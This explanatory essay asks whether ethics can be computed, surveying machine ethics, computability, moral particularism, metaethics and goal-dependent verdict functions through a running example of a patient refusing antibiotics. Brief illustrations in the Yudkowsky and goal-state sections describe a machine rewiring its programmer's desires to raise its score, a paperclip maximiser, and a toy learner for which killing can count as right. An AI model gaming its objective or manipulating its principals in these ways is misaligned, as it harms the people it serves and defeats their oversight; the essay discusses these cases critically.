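# Can ethics be computed? Whether a function for ethical analysis can be written, and what it would take

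## What computing an ethical verdict means

Computing an ethical verdict means working out what someone ought to do from a description of their situation, by following fixed steps that require no further judgement. The verdict is that an action is required, permitted or forbidden, or that it is better or worse than another action. The hope of calculating such verdicts is older than computers. In 1789 Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism, described a calculus of pleasures and pains. Since about 2005, philosophers and computer scientists in a small field called machine ethics have tried to write programs that do something similar.

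An adult patient with a bacterial infection refuses the antibiotics her doctor has recommended. The staff can accept her refusal, try again to persuade her, or treat her against her will. The right choice can depend on how dangerous the infection is, how likely the drug is to cure it, whether she understands what may happen without it, and whether pain, fear or pressure from her family is driving her decision. These are morally relevant features, meaning facts that can change the verdict. A function for ethical analysis would take in such facts and return a verdict on each of the three actions.

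### Why people want such a function

The most obvious reason to compute ethics is safety. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) lists preventing harm from increasingly autonomous machines as its first reason. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, have also made the bolder claim that ethics must become computable before anyone can make clear exactly how agents ought to act in a dilemma. They complain that moral philosophers too often work with artificial examples and give little thought to application. A programmer implementing the rule "Respect her choice unless the harm is serious" has to specify how serious the harm must be. A machine will also apply a theory consistently to cases its inventor never considered, which exposes contradictions in the theory. The AI researcher Toby Walsh, quoted in *A Review and Introduction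 to New Aspects of Digital and Computational Approaches* (Zenil, 2018), similarly says that having to write code forces people to define a more precise moral code.

The Andersons' claim is too strong. A definition can be exact without being computable. For example, mathematicians can define precisely what it means for a computer program to eventually stop, but no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will. Putting a theory into code also does not make the theory true. It is hard to deny the weaker claim that trying to write the program shows where a theory has gaps.

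There is also the matter of what sort of machine would count as a success. The philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, separates machines that merely behave acceptably from machines that reason about ethics. A cash machine belongs to the former group, which he calls implicit ethical agents. It pays out the right sum and limits daily withdrawals because its designers built those safeguards in, and nothing in it represents honesty or theft. An explicit ethical agent identifies ethically significant information in a variety of situations, works out what should be done, and finds a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. (Moor's other two kinds lie at the extremes. Anything whose actions have ethical effects is an ethical impact agent, even a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time, while a full ethical agent has consciousness, intentionality and free will,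 as a normal adult does.)

A hospital could build an implicit agent by fitting the drug cabinet with a lock that opens only when a signed consent form is on file. The lock would stop staff from medicating a patient against her will, but it would also stop them from medicating an unconscious man who would gladly have signed. An explicit agent would have to handle both cases by reasoning from what makes consent matter. The boundary between the two kinds of agent is not sharp, and Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allows that in some cases the difference may be only one of degree.

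### Functions, algorithms and computability

A mathematical function pairs each input with exactly one output, as squaring pairs 3 with 9. An ethical function's output can be that two actions are both permitted, but identical inputs must get identical verdicts. If the form that describes a patient has no line for fear, the function must give the same verdict for a terrified patient and a calm one with the same infection.

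An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions that any person or machine can follow without insight, such as the column addition children learn at school. A function is computable if some algorithm returns the right output for every input after finitely many steps. Multiplication of whole numbers, for example, is computable. Which functions are computable does not depend on the type of computer. In the 1930s Alonzo Church, Alan Turing, Kurt Gödel and others proposed very different definitions of computability, and all of them proved to cover the same functions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004).

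A yes-or-no question is called decidable if its answer is computable for every case it covers. Whether a whole number is prime is decidable, since one can try every smaller number as a divisor and then stop.

All of this concerns what a machine can do given unlimited time. A problem is tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input. Putting a list of names in alphabetical order is tractable, since even a clumsy method that compares every name with every other needs only about n² comparisons for n names. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) uses a salad bar to illustrate the contrast. A customer who judges each ingredient separately has to consider each one only once. But sun-dried tomato and pineapple may each be delicious and the two together disgusting, so a customer who wants the best possible salad,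 and has no shortcut, must consider all 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of n ingredients. Thirty ingredients make 1,073,741,823 salads, which would take about 34 years to try at one per second. Working faster helps little, because each new ingredient roughly doubles the number of salads. At a billion salads a second, fifty ingredients take 13 days and sixty take about 37 years.

Tractability describes how computation time grows with the size of the problem, so it is only a rough guide to how long a particular case will take. A method that is far too slow for comparing sixty actions may finish at once when there are only three, as at the patient's bedside.

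### Why the bare question is too easy

Under these definitions, the answer to "Can ethics be computed?" is yes, but that answer is worthless. A program that prints "permitted" for every input is an algorithm, and it computes a function from situations to verdicts. Its output would be "permitted" whether the staff held the patient down and injected her or did anything else.

Even if the verdicts must be correct, showing that they are computable for a single case doesn't help anyone decide what to do. Suppose that someone has described the patient's case completely, and that each of the three actions is in fact required, permitted or forbidden. There are then 27 possible sets of verdicts, and for each set there is a very short program that prints it. One of those programs prints the correct set, so the correct verdicts are computable, but we still don't know which program that is.

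The same method works for any finite collection of cases, because a program can store the verdicts in a table and look them up. If a page holds 3,000 characters drawn from a set of 100 symbols, there are 10⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible one-page descriptions, compared with about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. That number is still finite, so if each page has one right verdict, a table of all the verdicts exists in the mathematical sense and the function is computable, even though no one could write the table out or know what to put in it.

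A function is computable if an algorithm for it exists, even if no one can say which algorithm it is. For example, a function could return 1 on every input if Julius Caesar ate breakfast on the day he died, and 0 on every input if he did not. This function is computable because either the program that always prints 1 or the program that always prints 0 computes it, though historians will probably never know which one does.

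The question, then, is whether people can find a correct and useful ethical function and recognise it when they have it. Recognising it is a separate difficulty. Moor describes a program, named after the philosopher Nelson Goodman, that stores years by their last two digits. It compares dates correctly until the end of 1999, then treats later dates as earlier ones. Testers who had tried it on every date in their records would have found no fault. Similarly, an ethical function could agree with every verdict collected so far and give the wrong one for the next patient.

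### What "useful" requires

A useful function has to cover the cases people actually face, including the patient whose reason for refusing is on nobody's list, but it doesn't have to cover every conceivable case. Moor is willing to assume that no algorithm can tell us exactly what to do in every situation. He replies that people act ethically anyway, and that a robot might be given a procedure equivalent to the one they use to reach good decisions. Computers often find acceptable answers to problems for which no algorithm finds the best answer. A program that does this is still an algorithm and still computes a function, though not the perfectly correct one. Its value depends on how often the two functions agree and how bad the disagreements are. Moor's argument assumes that a machine could copy whatever people do when they decide well.

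The function also has to finish in time for someone to act on its verdict. An untreated infection may get worse by the hour, and even a correct verdict is useless if it arrives after the patient has died.

The function may also need to give reasons for its verdict. A nurse who gets back only the word "forbidden" cannot tell whether the function took account of the patient's fever, which may have left her too confused to refuse anything. Moor thinks reasons are also a better test of the machine than verdicts. People often disagree about ethics, so a mismatch between the machine's verdict and someone's opinion proves little, but its justifications can be compared with those of good human decision-makers. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in *Nature* in 2026, draws a similar distinction between moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate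 outputs, and moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A table of stored answers could perform very well without any moral competence. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar likewise object in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing evaluations mainly measure whether models match human judgements, and may miss the reasoning that real use requires.

Finally, the function has to do better than the judgement it replaces or assists. That judgement comes from tired and hurried people, so it may be easier to beat than an ideal. Moor gives the example of aid distribution after Hurricane Katrina, where he judges the human effort to have been dangerously incompetent and thinks a machine might one day be both more capable and fairer. If the function only advises, evaluators should measure whether staff who consult it decide better than staff who do not.

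Even if a machine clearly outperformed people, that would not settle who should decide. Moor points out that a person could justifiably prefer to choose her own next meal, even though a robot might be competent to choose it for her. The patient who refuses antibiotics could likewise prefer to make that decision personally, even if the machine had an excellent record.

### Standards and procedures

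Judging one set of verdicts better than another requires a standard of right action, and moral philosophers offer three main families of theory. Consequentialism makes the rightness of an action depend on its consequences; utilitarianism, the best-known version, counts the well-being of everyone affected. A consequentialist will compare how the patient and other people would fare under each of the three options. Deontology makes rightness depend on duties or rules. A deontologist may hold that forcing the drug on the patient violates a duty to respect her choice, even if it would make her healthier. Virtue ethics starts from moral character traits such as honesty and benevolence. A virtue ethicist will consider what a compassionate and sensible nurse would do at this bedside. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003), any plausible theory addresses consequences,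 rules and virtues, and the families differ over which is fundamental.

Picking an ethical theory does not by itself determine the function to be programmed, because a criterion of rightness is different from a decision procedure. The criterion is what makes an action right, whether or not anyone can tell, and the procedure is the set of steps an agent goes through in deciding. Critics had long complained that utilitarianism is unworkable, since nobody can calculate all the effects of an act on everyone for all time. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, answered that such complaints fail because they confuse the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consequentialism compares this to golf, where the laws of physics govern the flight of the ball but golfers do not calculate forces before they swing. Bentham himself did not expect anyone to have his calculus "strictly pursued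 previously to every moral judgment".

The criterion for a right act can even differ from the best procedure for choosing one. *Act utilitarianism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a gun with a misaligned sight. The criterion of a good shot is that it hits the target, but the best procedure may be to aim two feet to the right. Similarly, people who calculate the general welfare before each act may lower it, because they overlook less obvious effects, other people stop trusting them, and their friends dislike being treated as part of a calculation.

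A criterion can still be used to choose between procedures even if nobody consults it when following them, though some opponents argue that such a standard has lost its force. For example, an investor may judge investments by their total return and conclude that they should buy an index fund and stop thinking about it.

This is mostly good news for anyone hoping to compute ethics, because a program can give good verdicts without calculating what makes an action right. A hospital might tell its staff to accept a refusal from any adult who understands her condition and is deciding freely, and to try again otherwise. That procedure takes two checks. A consequentialist could endorse it without asking anyone to add up well-being at the bedside, perhaps arguing that doctors overrate their own treatments and that patients who fear force stay away from hospitals. The essay on the Forum suggests that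 using the utilitarian criterion directly may make sense for large decisions taken slowly, such as government or company policies. So the hospital might use a slow, elaborate function to write its rule on refusals, and give the nurse another that she can run in a minute.

If someone asks whether the nurse's rule is any good, its defenders have to show that its verdicts come close to the criterion's, at least in the cases that matter. They cannot do that unless they can say what the criterion is.

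## Whether right and wrong follow a pattern that can be written down

Nobody can state a criterion of rightness unless right and wrong follow some pattern. There is a quick argument that they do, and that someone could therefore write the pattern down:

1. Situations that are alike in every non-moral fact get the same moral verdict.
2. So there is a mapping that pairs each complete set of non-moral facts with one verdict.
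3. So someone could write that mapping down as a rule.

Few philosophers reject step 1, and step 2 follows from it. But step 3 does not follow from step 2.

### From the same facts to the same verdict

Step 1 is the thesis of supervenience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* illustrates it with a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. If a second embezzlement involved the same sum, method, trusting customers and consequences, and matched the first in every other way, it seems impossible that the second was right when the first was wrong. Likewise, if the hospital staff may accept one patient's refusal of antibiotics but not another's, the patients must differ in some other way, such as how well they understand the infection.

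The supervenience thesis has a weak and a strong version. Under weak supervenience, two things in the same possible world that share all their non-moral facts must also be morally alike. The right acts could then be those that maximise happiness in one possible world and those that exemplify virtue in another, with no reason for the difference. Under strong supervenience, things that share all their non-moral facts must be morally alike even if they are in different possible worlds. People constantly ask what would be right in situations that have never arisen, so a single function that covers all these situations needs the strong version.

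It is hard to say which facts count as non-moral. If they are the natural facts, the thesis leaves out possible gods and spirits, whose dealings with people might matter morally. If they are all the facts except ethical ones, the thesis could fail if goodness is the same thing as pleasantness. Pleasantness would then be an ethical property, and two worlds might differ in pleasantness while sharing every non-ethical fact. Including every fact, ethical ones included, avoids both problems but makes the thesis trivial.

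Most philosophers who accept supervenience think that anyone who understands moral words must accept it. Roberts (2018), in *Why believe in normative supervenience?*, disagrees. Suppose an act was wrong because it was cruel, and cruel because it gratuitously harmed an innocent person. The harm was gratuitous because nothing justified it, and the person was innocent because she had done nothing wrong. Each explanation uses another moral word, and Roberts argues that our concepts don't guarantee that the explanations ever reach non-moral facts. If they never do, a program could still take "cruel" and "innocent" as inputs, but somebody would have to make those judgements first.

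### Why a mapping may have no rule

Even if supervenience is true, it is of limited use to a programmer. The facts that determine a verdict may include very distant ones, so each entry in the mapping may have to describe an entire possible world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) reports general agreement that such "supervenience functions" are not moral principles. They contain masses of irrelevant information, run through enormous lists of alternatives, and explain nothing. Because they take in all the facts, supervenience doesn't guarantee that two patients with identical hospital forms should get the same verdict.

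The mapping may also have no rule at all, as one can show by counting. There is no limit to how many people an act could affect, so there are infinitely many possible cases. A program, however long, is a finite string of symbols, so one can put all possible programs in a numbered list, starting with those one symbol long in alphabetical order, then those two symbols long, and so on. Mathematicians call a collection countable if such a list can include all its members.

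Suppose for simplicity that the cases also form a numbered list and that every verdict is either "permitted" or "forbidden". Strike out every program that fails to give a verdict on some case. The remaining list might begin like this:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | permitted | permitted | forbidden |
| Program 2 | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| Program 3 | permitted | forbidden | permitted |

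Reversing every verdict on the diagonal, starting from the top left, gives a mapping that forbids case 1, permits case 2, forbids case 3, and so on through the remaining cases. It disagrees with program 1 about case 1, with program 2 about case 2, and with every other program on the list about at least one case, so no program computes it. (The instruction to reverse the diagonal is not a program of this kind, because no program can work out which strings to strike out.) The same argument shows that no numbered list could contain all the mappings. There are uncountably many mappings and only countably many programs, so almost every mapping has no program. Almost every mapping also has no definition in English, since English definitions are finite strings too.

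If there are finitely many cases, a lookup table can always list the verdict for each, but hardly any such tables can be shortened. With two possible verdicts for each of the 10⁶⁰⁰⁰ one-page descriptions, again, there are 2 to the power of 10⁶⁰⁰⁰ different mappings, which is roughly a 1 followed by 3 × 10⁵⁹⁹⁹ zeros. The number of different billion-page rulebooks is a 1 followed by only 6 × 10¹² zeros, so almost none of the mappings can be expressed in a rulebook of that length.

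Morality could still be one of the mappings that have a rule. Multiplication is also one mapping among uncountably many, and it has a short rule. Getting from step 2 to step 3 requires some reason to think that morality is more like multiplication than like a mapping picked at random.

### Features that change sides

Moral particularists think the search for such a rule is a mistake. They deny that morality depends on principles, while generalists think it does. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, starts from holism about reasons, the view that a feature which counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all.

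If a remark is funny, that is usually a reason to make it, but during a eulogy it may be a reason to keep quiet. Other facts determine which way the humour counts. If the remark is also offensive, the offence may cancel the reason to make it rather than outweigh it. The humour may count only if the audience is appreciative, and it may count for more if the mood is too gloomy. Similarly, if a patient's husband wants her to take antibiotics, his wish may be a reason to raise the matter with her again, because he knows what she cares about, but if he has been bullying her, it may be a reason to send him out of the room and stop asking her.

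Holism on its own does not prevent a rule from being written. In the simple rule "multiply x by y", for example, raising x raises the answer when y is positive and lowers it when y is negative. Some traditional moral theories work in a similar way. On one reading of Kant, the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favour only if the act and the happiness are consistent with the categorical imperative, his supreme principle of morality. Dancy replies that if holism is true, any exceptionless principles would be "cosmic accidents". That would be a good reason not to expect such principles, but someone who found one could still program it.

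Particularists also need to claim that no finite rule determines how the reasons in a case combine into a verdict. The philosopher Selim Berker argues that they are committed to this claim, but that it undermines their own account of reasons. They explain a reason as something that "counts in favour" of an act, and it is hard to say what that amounts to if there is no finitely expressible way in which reasons add up to a verdict. But if particularists accept that there is such a way, they also have to accept a great many exceptionless principles.

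Richard Holton has proposed a milder view, on which each moral truth has a principle that explains it, but no finite set of principles explains them all. A short program can generate each of the infinitely many truths of addition, so Holton's view rules out an ethical function only if no program can generate the principles. He also thinks that sound principles contain a hidden clause, "and that's it", which means that no other principle overrides this one in the case at hand. For example, an act is wrong if it is a lie "and that's it". A programmer would have to spell out how to check that the clause holds, which could be most of the work of writing the function.

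John McDowell reached a similar position in 1979 by thinking about virtue. He argued that a virtuous person's outlook is uncodifiable. However carefully someone turns it into rules, there will be cases where applying them mechanically seems plainly wrong to the virtuous person. She knows what to do, he wrote, "not by applying universal principles, but by being a certain kind of person". This is a persuasive description of how good people decide, but it doesn't show that right and wrong follow no rules. People can see at a glance that a sentence is ungrammatical even when they can't state the rule it breaks, and grammar may still have rules. The failure of every rulebook so far also doesn't prove that the next one will fail.

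McDowell supports his view with Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule. A pupil who has learned to add 2 reaches 1,000 and then writes 1,004 and 1,008, insisting that he is going on as before. Giving him another rule for interpreting the first doesn't guarantee success, because he may misread that one too. McDowell concludes that understanding a concept is never just a matter of having a formula. Even if he is right, the argument applies equally to adding 2, which is computable, so it doesn't show that ethics can't be computed.

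### Learning from examples

In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000) give a reason to believe that right and wrong follow a pattern. A child learns the word "right" by hearing people apply it to a limited number of acts, and then applies it to new ones, mostly in ways that other speakers accept. If right acts had nothing in common that distinguished them from wrong ones, she would have nothing to learn from the examples and could only guess at new cases.

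They also think that the pattern must lie in the descriptive facts, since these are what people respond to. Each new fact we learn about an act can change our judgement of it. For example, we learn that someone broke a promise and conclude that the act was wrong. We then learn that breaking it was necessary to save a life, and decide that the act was right. Later we find out that many more people died as a result, and return to our first judgement.

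Particularists can accept that people learn moral words from examples but deny that what they learn can be stated in non-moral terms. McNaughton and Rawling, in *Naturalism and Normativity*, compare reasons to tin openers. Every tin opener is a physical object, but physics has no concept of purpose, so in physical terms tin openers are a senseless assortment. People who have had to open tins can still recognise a new design immediately. Moral similarity could likewise be obvious to people with moral concerns but impossible to state in purely descriptive terms. This is what particularists mean when they call the moral "shapeless" with respect to the natural.

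Jackson, Pettit and Smith object that shapelessness would break the connection between words and the world, because a word applies to a thing because of what the thing is like. Tsu argues in *Shapelessness and predication* that this objection is weaker than it looks, but does not claim to prove that the moral is shapeless. The claim that the meaning of "right" contains no descriptive pattern is also weaker than the claim that right acts have no such pattern. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone could still discover a pattern among right acts if the weaker claim is true, and analysing concepts is not enough to establish the stronger one.

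The tin opener example also doesn't quite prove what particularists need it to. A person sorts tin openers from other objects with a finite brain that responds to light, sound and touch, so there is, in principle, a finite physical description of how that brain sorts things. The description might run to billions of pages and teach a physicist nothing about tin openers, but a program doesn't have to explain anything. The particularist's best answer is that such a description would capture what people call right, including their mistakes, rather than what is right. I think that answer succeeds, but it leaves room for a program that learns to imitate human verdicts from examples without anyone stating a principle.

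Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, two generalists, extend the argument from learning. They argue that wise people judge reliably even in situations unlike any they have met, and that this would be impossible unless a finite number of considerations mattered and a finite number of conditions affected each. Critics reply that McKeever and Ridge exaggerate how far wisdom extends, and that a wise person may fail when circumstances are completely new. If the critics are right, a program with the same limits might still be useful on an ordinary ward.

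### One function, many or none

The argument so far depends on the assumption that there are correct moral verdicts for a pattern to fit. Metaethics, the study of what moral judgements are, covers whether such verdicts exist and what makes them correct.

Moral realists hold that some acts are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. If so, there is one correct mapping, and when two people give incompatible verdicts on the same case, at least one of them is mistaken. Realism doesn't guarantee that the mapping follows a rule. A realist who thinks that being right just is maximising human happiness already has a rule. Realists who think that moral properties are a separate kind of thing disagree about whether there are moral principles. G. E. Moore defended them, while many particularists reject them.

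Relativists hold that a moral judgement is true or false only relative to a framework, such as a culture's moral code or one person's values, so each framework would have its own function. A programmer could combine these into a single function that takes both the situation and the framework as inputs. The user would still have to know which framework to enter, and the patient and the hospital might enter different ones.

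Expressivists think that calling an act wrong expresses an attitude towards it, such as disapproval, and does not report a fact. They can still accept a version of supervenience that applies to judges: anyone who judges two cases differently while believing them alike in every non-moral respect is making a mistake. This requires only consistency, and a great many mappings satisfy it, including some horrible ones. An expressivist can program a set of attitudes and defend it, but has no mapping independent of attitudes to check it against.

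It is even unclear why an anti-realist, a person who denies that there are mind-independent moral facts, should want a rule. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers an anti-realist who asks why anyone should fit a simple rule to their moral judgements when they could go on judging case by case. One objection is that a slaveholder could have said the same thing. Carlsmith notes that the anti-realist still has to explain in what sense the slaveholder was wrong, and why being more systematic would have corrected him.

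Error theorists hold that people who make moral judgements are trying to report facts, but that no such facts exist. If they are right, no function can return correct moral verdicts, because there are none. Supervenience then holds only trivially, because no two situations ever differ morally. A program could still work out what a particular moral code requires, just as a person can work out what the rules of chess allow without believing that anyone ought to play chess.

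### Morality as a computation

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher, has proposed that morality is something like a computation. In *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008), he responded to the philosopher Toby Ord, who had summarised Yudkowsky's position as the claim that "I should do X" means "I would try to do X if I were fully informed". Yudkowsky rejected the summary because it makes rightness depend on whatever a person ends up wanting.

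Yudkowsky imagines a machine built to do what its programmer wants. It scores one point for each unit of something the programmer wants weakly and two for each unit of something the programmer wants strongly. If the programmer weakly wants something scarce, the machine can score higher by altering the programmer's brain to create a strong desire for something plentiful, such as iron atoms, and then supplying iron. He compares this to a calculator that, given 2 + 3, answers the question "What will I display?" instead of "What is 2 + 3?", so anything it displays is correct.

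He argues that people are like the ordinary calculator. When they wonder what they should do, they are asking a fixed question, roughly "What will save my people? How can we all have more fun?" and perhaps a thousand other things. They cannot state the question in full, because it is enormously complicated and they cannot directly see how their own minds work. But it has an answer that doesn't change when their desires do. *By Which It May Be Judged* compares this answer to the product of the numbers of apples in two piles on a table, one of two and one of three. The product is 6, even though grinding up the table would not reveal a 6 anywhere.

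The proposal helps explain how anyone could begin to look for the right mapping among uncountably many. Yudkowsky argues in *Could Anything Be Right?* that to a mind with no knowledge of morality, no procedure would seem more likely than any other to compute it. People, however, start with the moral responses they already have.

Ord wanted to know exactly which question a given person is asking. Suppose Mary values only her own pleasure, but certain arguments would lead her to value everyone's. Yudkowsky answered that Mary's question includes her present concern and her responsiveness to those arguments, and that "should" refers to what she would arrive at by following them through. Allan Crossman, another commenter, suspected this was relativism, because nothing makes one person's question more correct than another's except the standards contained in the questions themselves. Ord agreed.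 Yudkowsky's defence is that people share a moral frame of reference that an alien machine would lack. That may explain why people often understand one another's moral arguments, but if two people were asking different questions, there would be two functions.

The software engineer Wei Dai, in *Morality Isn't Logical*, objects to describing morality as a kind of logic. In a consistent system of logic, someone who has checked a proof can accept its conclusion without worrying that another proof will establish the opposite. But people overturn moral arguments all the time, and for all anyone knows, a person who heard the same arguments in a different order or mood would reach entirely different conclusions. Someone's opinions about fairness may change at random as they think about it.

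One reader responded with a syllogism: every lie is forbidden, this would be a lie, so this is forbidden. The argument is valid, but another reader pointed out that someone who would have to lie to keep nuclear launch codes from terrorists will probably reject the first premise rather than accept the conclusion. Logic doesn't determine which they should do.

A commenter called RobbBB compared moral thinkers to the Pythagoreans, who reasoned carelessly about numbers and quarrelled over whether irrational numbers exist. Later mathematicians still managed to make the subject precise. Wei Dai replied that he had claimed only that nobody yet knows how to reason carefully about morality, and that it may turn out to be impossible. The analogy with arithmetic is also weakened by the fact that two people who disagree about 19 × 103 can settle it by counting pebbles, while there is no comparable way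 to settle an argument about fairness.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never claimed to have an "effective" description of morality, meaning one that could be followed without relying on one's own sympathies. He had claimed that such a description exists for people's moral reasons, and that one would also exist for an idealised version of those reasons. Wei Dai thought this claim was too weak if it means that an algorithm can describe moral thinking, because the same is true of literary criticism. He thought it was too strong if it means that moral reasons form a consistent set of axioms, because nobody has shown that they do.

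I think Wei Dai's dilemma holds for the second half of Yudkowsky's claim. Because a brain is finite, it is plausible that a program could reproduce someone's present moral thinking, but this doesn't show that a program could idealise that thinking. Yudkowsky himself allowed in the 2008 discussion that people might reach different conclusions if they heard the arguments in different orders. Suppose a nurse will decide that forced treatment is always wrong if she hears first about bodily autonomy, but that it is sometimes right if she hears first about a patient who died of a curable infection. If she will never change her mind in either case, there is no single verdict that she would reach after hearing all the arguments.

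Yudkowsky suggested examining all the paths and looking for coherence among the results. That could take a lot of work, since ten arguments can be arranged in 3,628,800 different orders. It also doesn't produce a verdict where the results conflict. Someone could stipulate an order, but Yudkowsky accepts that any choice of order can be challenged on moral grounds.

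## How the verdict depends on the goal state

A programmer doesn't have to wait until philosophers agree on whether right and wrong follow a pattern. She can write a function now, provided that someone tells her what it should aim at. An ethical function may appear to need only the facts of the case and a list of possible actions, but it has a further argument, which often stays hidden in the code:

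verdict = f(situation, options, goal state)

The goal state is the condition of the world that the function treats as the one to bring about. The simplest function of this kind calculates how likely each option is to lead to the goal state and requires the option most likely to do so. In symbols, it selects the option *a* with the highest P(*g* | *s*, *a*), the probability of reaching goal state *g* if someone does *a* in situation *s*. If two options tie for the highest probability, it permits both and forbids the rest.

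### One patient, three verdicts

Some invented figures for the patient who refuses antibiotics show how much the hidden argument matters:

| Goal state | Accept her refusal | Try to persuade her | Force the drug on her |
|---|---|---|---|
| She survives | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| The decision is hers | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.855 | 0 |

Persuasion scores 0.95 in the second row because a tired patient may agree just to make the staff go away.

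The function selects force if the goal is "she survives", acceptance if the goal is "the decision is hers", and persuasion if the goal is both. The staff enter the same facts each time, and the code does not change.

Each figure in the bottom row is the product of the two above it, which is correct only if the two chances are independent. The verdict here doesn't depend on that assumption. Persuasion fails to save the patient 10% of the time and takes the decision from her 5% of the time. Even if those failures never coincide, persuasion achieves both parts of the goal 85% of the time, which is still more often than acceptance does.

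A small change in the wording of the goal can also change the verdict. "She survives" has to mean survival until some date. Forced treatment may give her the best chance of being alive next week, but perhaps not in ten years if it frightens her away from hospitals. The philosopher Steve Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, makes a similar point about a machine whose goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. Someone has to decide whether staples count, whether a paperclip too small to hold paper counts, and whether paperclips count if the machine has turned everyone who could use them into paperclips.

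### Goal states, value functions and constraints

The world either reaches a goal state or it doesn't, so the goal "she survives" treats a full recovery and survival with lasting kidney damage as equally good. A value function gives each outcome a number, so it can rank the full recovery higher. Suppose the patient has agreed to treatment and there are two drugs. One saves 95% of patients but leaves half of the survivors with lasting kidney damage, while the other saves 92% and causes no kidney damage. The goal "she survives" selects the first drug. If a value function gives 10 to a full recovery, 6 to survival with kidney damage and 0 to death, the first drug scores 7.6 on average and the second scores 9.2.

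A constraint removes options before the function compares them. If the staff may never inject a competent adult against her will, force is ruled out, and the function selects persuasion for the goal "she survives". It also selected persuasion for the goal "both", but the two standards can give different verdicts. If persuasion were more heavy-handed and left the decision hers only 85% of the time, its score for "both" would fall to 0.765 and the function would select acceptance. Under the constraint with the goal of survival, it would still select persuasion, because trying to persuade someone is not injecting her. A stricter constraint might forbid any risk of taking the decision from her. That would rule out persuasion even if it left the decision hers 95% of the time, and a constraint that allows no risk at all could forbid nearly everything a hospital does.

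Engineers build systems that combine these elements. *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, by Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, describes planners that pursue an objective through a series of uncertain steps while respecting separate ethical constraints.

These standards are separate from the purpose of the person whose action the function evaluates. The doctor may want to save the patient, avoid a lawsuit or free the bed, and that purpose belongs in the description of the situation because it is a fact about the case. With the goal "she survives", the function selects force whatever the doctor's purpose. Some functions in the tradition of Immanuel Kant take the agent's purpose as an input, but they evaluate it rather than use it as their standard.

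The code also runs with a monstrous standard. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) discusses an example from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. In Cake or Death, a toy problem devised by Abel and colleagues, a program can bake a cake for three people or kill them, but it isn't told which is ethical. It can ask a companion. Baking scores 1 point if baking is ethical, and killing scores 3 if killing is. The best policy is to ask first and act on the answer. Knoks and Slavkovik point out that, by the program's own standard, killing the three people is sometimes morally right. Abel and colleagues may have meant this as a joke, or only as a possibility the program has to account for under uncertainty, but the calculation would be the same if they had been serious.

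### Commands with and without an "if"

A nurse who asks what she ought to do may feel cheated if the answer is "That depends on your goal." Kant gave this complaint its best-known form. He distinguished hypothetical imperatives, which tell people what to do as a means to something they want or might want, from categorical imperatives, which present an action as necessary in itself, "without regard to any other end". "If you want the patient to live, inject her" is hypothetical. Kant held that moral commands are categorical. If he was right, a function whose verdicts are all conditional on a goal doesn't give moral verdicts.

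In *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), the British philosopher Philippa Foot questioned whether moral commands have the special authority that Kant claimed for them. She agreed that the moral "should" differs from the "should" of ordinary advice. If we tell a traveller that he should take a certain train home, and then learn that he isn't going home, we withdraw the advice, but we don't withdraw a moral judgement when we learn that the person has no interest in complying.

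But etiquette works the same way. The rule that people should answer a third-person invitation in the third person applies even to someone who thinks it is nonsense. A club secretary who tells a member not to bring ladies into the smoking room doesn't say he was mistaken when he hears that the member is resigning tomorrow. Yet hardly anyone concludes that everyone has a reason to obey etiquette or club rules. So the fact that moral rules apply to people regardless of their wishes doesn't show that everyone has a reason to obey them either. Foot wrote that a man who sees no reason to be moral "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". He isn't necessarily irrational, because irrational people defeat their own purposes and he may be achieving his.

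Foot suspected that morality feels inescapable largely because parents and teachers drill it into children. Critics feared that her view would destroy morality. She replied that people can care about others' suffering or about justice without first believing that they must. The citizens who defended Leningrad during the siege did so out of devotion to the city, and it didn't seem to trouble them that they and their neighbours might not have felt it. Foot thought that moral people might likewise see themselves as volunteers.

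Her examples show that a verdict can ignore what the agent wants and still depend on a standard. The club secretary disregards the member's wishes but takes the club's rules for granted. Similarly, with the goal "the decision is hers", the function forbids the injection even if the doctor doesn't care about the patient's autonomy. To that extent its verdict is as unconditional as Kant required, but the function can't establish why that goal should matter to the doctor.

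Foot came to think that her argument rested on a mistake. In a later essay, quoted in a discussion thread called *Furthering Philippa Foot*, she said she had taken it "for granted that reasons had to be based on an agent's desires". The philosopher Voorhoeve, who interviewed her in 2002, explains that her book *Natural Goodness* treats moral judgement as part of a form of evaluation that applies only to living things. If that is right, the standard for judging human beings might come from the kind of creature they are, so nobody would have to choose it.

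### A goal inside the word "ought"

In *Oughts and Ends*, Stephen Finlay (2009) argues that every moral or practical "ought" refers to some end, whether or not the speaker mentions it. He starts with predictions such as "It ought to rain tomorrow", which means roughly that rain is more likely than the alternatives. He then proposes that "In order to evade arrest, Max ought to mingle with the crowd" is also a statement about probability. It means that if we knew nothing about which option Max prefers and learned only that he evaded arrest, mingling with the crowd would be the most likely thing for him to have done.

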